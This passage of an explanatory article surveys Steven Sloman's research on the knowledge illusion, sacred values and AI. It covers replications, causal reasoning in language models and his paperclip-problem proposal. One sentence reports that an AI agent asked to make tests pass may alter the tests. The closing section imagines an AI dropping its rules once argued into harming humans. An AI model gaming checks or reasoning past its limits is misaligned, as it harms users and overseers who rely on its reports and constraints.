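These findings were consistent with one another, but the samples were small and the changes in opinion slight. Fernbach and colleagues reported that explainers and reason-givers differed significantly in how far they moderated their views (p < 0.05), but their statistic (F = 3.90, with 1 and 110 degrees of freedom) gives a p-value of about 0.051. The miss is trivial, but it left little room for a weaker result in a replication.

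Replications gave weaker results. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (2021), Crawford and Ruscio repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. They registered their plans in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a favourable analysis after seeing the data. People again felt that they understood less after trying to explain a policy, but their positions were no less extreme, and none of the key effects reached statistical significance. Crawford and Ruscio also checked whether the original samples were large enough to detect effects as small as the new ones, and only one effect passed. Giving reasons strengthened people's views, as older research would predict, although the 2013 experiment had found no overall change.

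The largest test, *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024), found the opposite. In three replications with 5,139 citizens of Hong Kong, people held more extreme positions when they set out their understanding of a policy. Hong Kong was an unusual setting after its political conflict, and the policies were more controversial than the American ones. Even so, if explanation reliably moderated people's views, a sample that large should have shown some sign of it.

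Some evidence supports Sloman. *Extremism, knowledge, and overconfidence in the covid-19 restriction times* reports that people who lost more confidence in their understanding of Covid-19 after an explanation task also tended to moderate their views more. But this is a correlation, and the 2013 experiments had found a similar one. Attempts to extend the idea have also had little success. In *I Know That I Know Nothing*, Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo hoped that dispelling the illusion would make people less prejudiced against groups they think hold different opinions, but an initial preregistered experiment with 296 people did not support this.

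So trying to explain a policy makes people feel they understand it less, but it probably doesn't make them more moderate. The feeling of ignorance may still be useful. In *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, Meyers, Turpin and colleagues found that people normally give economists' views on an economic question no more weight than the general public's. After failing to explain the issue, people moved further towards the economists' views. Failing to explain something irrelevant, such as how a helicopter takes off, had the same effect.

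Sloman would probably welcome that result, because he doesn't expect voters to master every issue. He told Brown University that voters need to know whom to rely on, and suggested that scientists with no financial conflicts are better guides to environmental damage than industry groups. His co-author Rabb warned in The Brown Daily Herald (2017) that depending on others can also produce an echo chamber where nobody understands the subject thoroughly.

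People with strong opinions about science also tend to be confident in their own understanding of it, even when that confidence is not justified, according to *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* (Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues, 2023). This finding is a correlation, so it doesn't depend on the failed experiments, but it also doesn't show that overconfidence causes extreme attitudes. A person who distrusts vaccines for some other reason may afterwards conclude that they know better than the doctors.

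*The Knowledge Illusion* came out before most of this. In a *New York Times* review quoted by the student journalist Reynolds, the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote that the book hammered "another nail into the coffin of the rational individual". That line fits the experiments on overconfidence better than the book's main argument, because relying on people who know more than you do is usually rational. Sloman and Fernbach call the confusion about who knows what as much a feature of the mind as a bug. The 2013 policy study has held up worst. The claim that we depend on a community of knowledge doesn't rest on that study, but it was the best evidence that correcting the illusion would calm political arguments.

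### Sacred values

People may keep some political views after failing to explain a policy because those views never depended on how the policy works. Sloman wrote about such views in *The Cost of Conviction*, published by MIT Press in May 2025, which contrasts two ways of making a decision. In what he calls consequentialist reasoning, a person weighs the likely outcomes of each option. A person with a sacred value applies a rule that some action is right or wrong whatever its consequences. He says in Brown University's *Steve Sloman Releases New Book, “The Cost of Conviction”* (2025) that "we rely more on sacred values than we should," and he blames this for polarisation and even war.

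Sacred values are attractive because they spare people trade-offs. Someone buying a house has to decide how much extra commuting a bigger living room is worth, and no formula will tell them. Someone who doesn't drink never has to ask whether they have had enough. As Sloman, in *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, points out, people can also tell themselves that they are avoiding the trade-off out of principle and not laziness. (The article is adapted from the book.)

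The same feature makes disputes harder to settle, because a person who won't make trade-offs has nothing to bargain with. The article relies mainly on other researchers' experiments. The political scientist Timothy Ryan asked people whether they would rather raise taxes or cut benefits to keep Social Security, the American state pension, from running out of money. He also asked how far their answer reflected their core moral beliefs. Those with more moralised views resisted compromise more and even wanted to punish politicians who compromised. Ryan also offered people extra money to let the researchers donate to an opposing lobby group, and relatively few of those with strong moral convictions accepted.

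Another political scientist, Morgan Marietta, had students read arguments about issues such as gay marriage, the death penalty and guns. Some read absolute statements of principle that did not mention consequences, and others read arguments about consequences alone. Those who read the absolute statements were more likely to say that the issue was too important to leave to normal democratic politics, but the absolute language did not change which side they were on.

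The anthropologist Scott Atran, who studied people in violent conflicts, found that offering Palestinians and Jews money to work with the other side made both groups more disgusted and more willing to use violence. A symbolic gesture that recognised the other side's sacred values, such as an apology, made people more willing to consider its demands.

Ryan's data are good evidence that some convictions don't respond to ordinary bargaining, but they fit Sloman's theory less neatly than he suggests. Ryan measured moral conviction, which may not be the same as having an absolute rule. Sloman attributes the outrage to sacred values rather than moral conviction, arguing that "moral" has too many meanings and "sacred value" has a more precise definition. A precise definition makes a theory easier to test, but Ryan's data don't show which of the two was responsible.

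Sloman thinks we need sacred values, and one chapter of *The Cost of Conviction* is called "Why sacred values are essential". He says morality requires us to hold some things sacred, such as not harming others. Sacred values also bind communities together, and people often have to uphold them to remain members in good standing. But a community that defines itself by its values also defines who is outside it, and he thinks this easily turns into hostility.

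He admits to a sacred value of his own. He believes that only electric cars should be manufactured in the near future, supports government mandates to bring this about, and would not want the question put to a vote, because he thinks most citizens know too little about it. The example blurs his distinction between sacred values and reasoning about consequences. He presumably came to care about fossil fuels because of what climate change will do, and only later stopped weighing the consequences. If a sacred value can begin as a conclusion about consequences, it may be hard for others to tell which kind of reasoning a person is using.

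Publishers Weekly called *The Cost of Conviction* (2025) persuasive and praised its accessible prose. In the book, Sloman advises people to talk about consequences where possible. He argues that supporters and opponents of gun control will not agree on whether carrying a concealed weapon is a right, but both want fewer murders and suicides, so they can discuss which policies would bring that about. He and Fernbach made a similar suggestion in 2013, that partisans should discuss how policies work before arguing over their preferences. The failed replications are a reason for caution, although a conversation between opponents is different from a person writing an explanation alone. Atran's findings better support another of Sloman's suggestions, to acknowledge the other side's sacred values before asking for anything.

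## How did he come to comment on AI, and what has he said?

Sloman first wrote about AI for general readers in *The Knowledge Illusion*. He and Fernbach thought that people rely on a community of knowledge, which includes the things they have made, but that an intelligent machine does not belong to it in the same way as a doctor or a mechanic. Their reason has become harder to assess as the machines have improved.

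### Tools, not collaborators

Their main example, in the extract that Nautilus published, is satellite navigation. A GPS device finds a good route and updates it for traffic, but it won't take the long way to your parents' house when you would rather be late, or go past the lake when there is a beautiful sunset. A programmer could add either feature, but the device cannot work out what you want, adopt it as its own aim and make a suggestion nobody planned for. It lacks shared intentionality, which the parent and child building a sandcastle have. "The machine is not a collaborator; it's a tool," they write, and they compare it to a microwave oven. They suspected that the obstacle was awareness, because to share a goal, a computer would have to keep track of what each party knows and reflect on its own thinking, and nobody knew how to program that.

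They also described an "automation paradox". As an automated system becomes more reliable, its operators depend on it more and pay less attention, so they are less able to step in when it fails. Their example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the ocean in 2009, killing 228 people. The plane had stalled, meaning it was flying too slowly for its wings to hold it up. Pilots learn early in training to recover by lowering the nose and adding power, but the copilot tried to raise the nose. Sloman and Fernbach cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which concluded that pilots relied too much on automation and lacked basic manual flying skills.

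They concluded that people must oversee machines, "just being there in case something goes terribly wrong". But the paradox weakens this safeguard, since a pilot who has stopped paying attention is not much use when something does go wrong. The paradox also doesn't depend on machines lacking shared intentionality, because a captain who left all the flying to an excellent human copilot would lose skill too.

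They also wrote that machines always have to obey their programs and will do the wrong thing in a situation the designer did not foresee. This was a surprising claim from Sloman, who had built neural networks, which can handle inputs that nobody planned for. It has since aged badly. In 2026, AI agents (language models that use software tools to carry out tasks) choose their own intermediate steps and suggest things their users didn't ask for. For example, an agent may well suggest the lake to a user who mentions dreading dinner with their parents.

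Helpful behaviour alone doesn't establish that an agent shares your goal in Sloman's sense. Agents can also take the initiative in ways that defeat the purpose of the task. For example, an agent that is supposed to make a program pass its tests may alter the tests. That fits Sloman and Fernbach's warning that the technology doesn't understand what people are trying to accomplish.

Sloman now seems less sure who can share a goal. In the Faithful Politics podcast interview *Why We Think the Way We Do with Cognitive Scientist Steven Sloman*, he treated it as an open question whether chimpanzees can, and mentioned that some people think dogs are better at it. If researchers cannot settle the question for chimpanzees by observing their behavior, they will probably struggle to settle it for machines.

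### Lamps, candles and causal models

Sloman's work on causes led him to co-write a paper on robots. *Using Human-Guided Causal Knowledge for More Generalized Robot Task Planning* (Tatlidil, Liu and colleagues, 2021) started from the observation that people are good at adapting an old solution to a new setting, while the machine learning systems of the time were not. The researchers supposed that people can do this because causal models inform their solutions. Someone who understands what wax does in a candle can see that a container of oil would do the same job, but a program that has only learned to connect wax to a wick fails when there is no wax.

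They built an interface that let people give a causal model to a robot's planning program. Participants saw a labelled picture of an object that produces light and wrote down what each relevant part does. For a desk lamp, they might write that the base and cables provide electricity and that the bulb turns electricity into light. They then linked these functions with causal rules that ended in "light". The model defined success for the planner, which earned a reward when it had assembled parts whose functions would produce light. Participants could check the resulting plan and correct their model if the plan was wrong.

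To test whether a model transferred, the researchers showed participants a second object, such as a flashlight after a desk lamp. Participants matched its parts to the functions they had already named, but could not change the model. If the planner could then assemble the flashlight, the researchers counted this as "near-generalization", because both objects run on electricity. The other pair was a candle and a kerosene lamp, which both burn fuel. The researchers left "far-generalization", such as going from a desk lamp to a candle, for a later experiment.

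Nine Brown undergraduates took part. Most expressed reasonable models and some of the models transferred, though the paper gives no success rate. One participant's model failed because it didn't give any flashlight part the function of turning electricity into light. The participant had also written that the flashlight's case holds things together, a function missing from the desk-lamp model. Tatlidil and colleagues thought some participants had misunderstood the task and were describing every part, including those that don't help produce light.

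The researchers called the evidence preliminary, and it does little to test their hypothesis. No comparison group described the objects differently, and the participants did the hard part of the transfer themselves when they recognised that batteries do the same job as a power cable. The experiment suggests that people with minimal instruction can put a causal model into a form that a planner can use. Later the researchers hoped to collect models from many people and have a neural network extract a single model from them, which they expected to be more accurate than the average person's.

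A language model can now explain how a flashlight works without this kind of help. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) tested how well such models reason about causes by giving four of them problems that 48 people had answered in an earlier study. In each problem, two independent causes could produce the same effect. In one version, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each led to high socio-economic mobility.

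A good reasoner should do what researchers call "explaining away". Suppose an effect has only two possible causes, each present half the time and each enough to produce the effect. Seeing the effect raises the probability of the first cause from 1/2 to 2/3. Learning that the second cause is present lowers it back to 1/2, because the second cause already accounts for the effect. Someone reasoning by association would instead treat one cause as a sign of the other.

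People explained away only weakly. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus did so more strongly, which put them closer to the ideal than people were, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro judged that the presence of one cause made the other more likely. Developers have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus with much stronger models. However, the problems stated the causal structure in words and asked only what to infer from observations, so they did not test whether a model can tell observing from intervening, the central distinction in *Causal Models*. Dettki and colleagues also found that the subject matter affected the models' answers more than people's, which suggests that the models relied more on prior knowledge of each field.

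Other researchers use language models as a source of causal claims. *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system called DEMOCRITUS, which uses a language model to generate topics, causal questions about them and plausible causal statements. These statements are hard to combine into a coherent whole because they are fragmentary, sometimes ambiguous and may contradict one another. In this respect a language model is more like Sloman's community of knowledge than like a single expert, because its training data includes what many people, who did not necessarily agree, have written about causes.

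### "Biggest insight"

In 2023 a paper from Meta cited Sloman's 1996 article in describing "System 2 Attention", a method in which a language model rewrites a prompt to remove irrelevant or leading material before answering it. The Artificiality Institute invited him back on its podcast to discuss the paper.

Sloman gave his general view of chatbots in an interview with the *Brown Political Review*. The interview must date from between October 2023 and May 2025, because Reynolds asked him about the letter that Harvard student groups signed after Hamas's attacks, and he was still finishing *The Cost of Conviction*. She asked whether generative AI worried him as a kind of hive that distils the knowledge of many communities. He replied that people have always taken advice from others without knowing how those people work, and that advice from AI is no more mysterious. People have hidden motives,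 he said, and sometimes they don't know their own and make up a justification. He said AI can make things up too, but researchers can probe a machine in ways they can't probe a human.

When Reynolds suggested that Sloman was less concerned than many other scholars, Sloman said that generative AI had offered the "biggest insight" into how the mind works, the question he had studied for decades. He added that it was not a complete explanation.

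Sloman is right that other people are opaque, but we choose advisers by their training and record, not by understanding their brains. He has himself said that voters need to know whom to rely on. A chatbot answers questions about tax and heart disease in the same confident tone, which makes it harder to know when to trust it.

*Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, a 2026 commentary, raises a related problem and cites *The Knowledge Illusion*. Calculators may have made people worse at mental arithmetic, but they did not damage our collective understanding of arithmetic, because the rules are precise and anyone can look them up. Language models take over more complex work, and their sources are not transparent. The commentary also argues that these models cannot think, because they contradict themselves without noticing. This argument is much less convincing now that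 AI systems write long mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line.

Sloman told Reynolds that he was more concerned about the unforeseen consequences of a technology that changes almost everything people do, and he compared it with television. He also worried about deepfakes, because they replace what people see and hear with something that isn't real. Ordinary fake news bothered him less, since newspapers had printed propaganda during the First World War. In October 2024 he gave a summit talk on whether AI could make people believe things.

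### Do people understand the chatbots they use?

Other researchers have studied the illusion of explanatory depth in people's understanding of AI. Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, hoped that students who discovered how little they understood ChatGPT would be less willing to hand in its text as their own. In spring 2023 they asked 170 students, most of them at university, to rate how well they understood ChatGPT, how likely they were to submit its text in an assignment, and how morally acceptable doing so would be. Then 80 students explained step by step how ChatGPT produces its answers, while the other 90 read a warning based on one that a university had sent to its students.

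Students who tried to explain ChatGPT felt afterwards that they understood it less, but they were no less likely to use its text and found doing so no less acceptable. The warning didn't change these ratings either, and students who read it felt that they understood ChatGPT better, which the researchers had not expected. The students' average likelihood of using the text started at only 2.9 on a seven-point scale, so it had little room to fall.

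The result resembles the failed replications of the policy study, in which people lost confidence in their understanding but kept their opinions. Elsayed and Verheyen cite an experiment by Sloman and Vives (2022) that may help to explain it. In that experiment, trying to explain a policy made people's views less extreme when the policy raised a question about consequences, but not when it involved a sacred value. If students see cheating as simply right or wrong, how well they understand the software shouldn't affect their opinions.

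They also describe an earlier study by Chromik and colleagues (2021), who had people act as lenders. Participants saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI system's prediction of the risk. The system had features meant to make it understandable, but most participants said they understood it less well after writing an explanation of how it made its predictions.

Both studies are about how well people understand the AI itself. The knowledge illusion would be a different mistake, in which people get an answer from a chatbot and then think they knew it themselves, as they seem to do after searching the internet. The 2026 commentary cites several studies in which people who relied on language models were less engaged and learned less, though it calls this research very new and preliminary. Learning less also does not show that people overrate what they have learned.

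### Intuition without deliberation?

By 2025, Sloman was explaining language models in terms of his two systems. He told Faithful Politics that modern AI "blows me away", and compared it to human intuition, which also works by completing patterns from memory. In SecureTalk's *Why Security Leaders Struggle With Security Culture* (2025), he used sums to illustrate the difference between intuition and deliberation. For most people, the answer to 7 + 5 just comes to mind, but adding 362 and 471 takes steps that they are aware of going through. He thought language models were more intuitive than people because they have so much more information to draw on, but that in deliberation "they're nowhere near what humans can do", though he allowed that they might get there.

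He also told SecureTalk that Rumelhart had been one of his advisers in graduate school, which clears up at least part of the uncertainty about who trained him. Developers still train language models with backpropagation, which Rumelhart helped create. Sloman said it was no surprise that models with origins in psychology laboratories resemble people.

His claim about deliberation was doubtful even when he made it. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) describes how developers, often with two-system theories explicitly in mind, had begun rewarding models for good step-by-step reasoning and having them compare several lines of reasoning before answering. The models still made mistakes that look associative. In an old riddle, a boy's father has died and a surgeon says "I can't operate on him – he's my son". The solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. When people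 gave leading models a version in which the surgeon says that he or she *can* operate, and asked how this was possible, the models still gave the same answer.

But by late 2026 AI systems were solving mathematical problems that specialists had tried and failed to solve, and it is hard to see how they could do this by intuition alone. Sloman could reply that deliberation requires awareness of the steps, and a model may write out its steps without being aware of anything. That may be true, but a point about consciousness doesn't support the claim "nowhere near what humans can do", which is about ability.

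Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown, has a different view of what these networks can do. According to Edwards and Edwards on the Artificiality Institute's podcast *Stay Human*, she and her collaborators have shown that language models have abilities that researchers once thought required explicit symbols. In 1996 Sloman attributed symbol processing to the rule-based system. If a neural network can also do that system's work, language models are more than a model of intuition.

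The Behavioural Insights Team also notes that psychologists have been moving away from the idea of two distinct systems and towards a spectrum. In one study it describes, researchers wrote questions that each had two valid answers, one intuitive and one analytical, and trained a series of language models on different blends of the two. Models trained more on the analytical answers did better at arithmetic, those trained more on the intuitive answers did better at common-sense problems, and performance changed smoothly in between. The study shows that a machine can give both kinds of answer without a separate system for each, though it can't show how people think.

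### Sacred values for machines

Sloman has also thought about how to prevent an AI catastrophe. He told SecureTalk that he had recently written a grant proposal about the paperclip problem, a thought experiment in which an AI is told to make as many paperclips as possible and might decide to get rid of all humans because they use resources that could become paperclips. Sloman proposed to start by teaching the AI sacred values. He thought that once it had internalised them, it might make better decisions about consequences, partly because its values would match its user's. The funder rejected the proposal "out of hand", and he said he had no idea why.

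He has written a book about the drawbacks of sacred values, but he has always said that people need some of them, and he told SecureTalk that he would not want a friend who had none. Giving an AI such values also has an obvious attraction. An AI whose only goal is to make more paperclips has no reason to spare anyone, but with an absolute rule against killing, it would not kill for any number of paperclips.

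SecureTalk's host, Justin Beals, objected that people don't agree on which values should come first. Sloman agreed that cultures differ and said the problem was worse, because groups sometimes choose their sacred values to be as different as possible from a rival group's. If so, an AI that shares its user's sacred values might be safe for the user and hostile to the user's opponents.

Sloman also said in the interview that colleagues had shown him analyses in which petrol engines came out better than electric cars. This offended one of his sacred values, but he said that if the analysis was correct, he should live by it. That is a good attitude in a person, but it raises another difficulty for AI. An AI that dropped its rules whenever it found a convincing argument might eventually find one for getting rid of humans, while an AI that never dropped them would be as uncompromising as the people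 he criticises in *The Cost of Conviction*. He did not say how he would deal with this.

Helen and Dave Edwards, who host the Artificiality Institute's podcast, say that Sloman's role as an adviser is to help connect cognitive science with questions about "human-AI collaboration and co-evolution". Their wording contrasts with his 2017 claim that people don't collaborate with machines.

His third appearance on their podcast came out on 15 February 2026. In their summary, Edwards and Edwards write that attitudes to AI have come to resemble sacred values. Some people are certain it will save the world, others are convinced it is fundamentally evil, and both positions are simpler than facing the uncertainty. This is plausible for some people, but a strong opinion about AI need not be a sacred value. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer, or to kill everyone, is making a prediction about consequences,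 however confidently. One way to tell the difference is to ask what evidence would change the person's mind, or to offer them a compromise, as Ryan did with Social Security.
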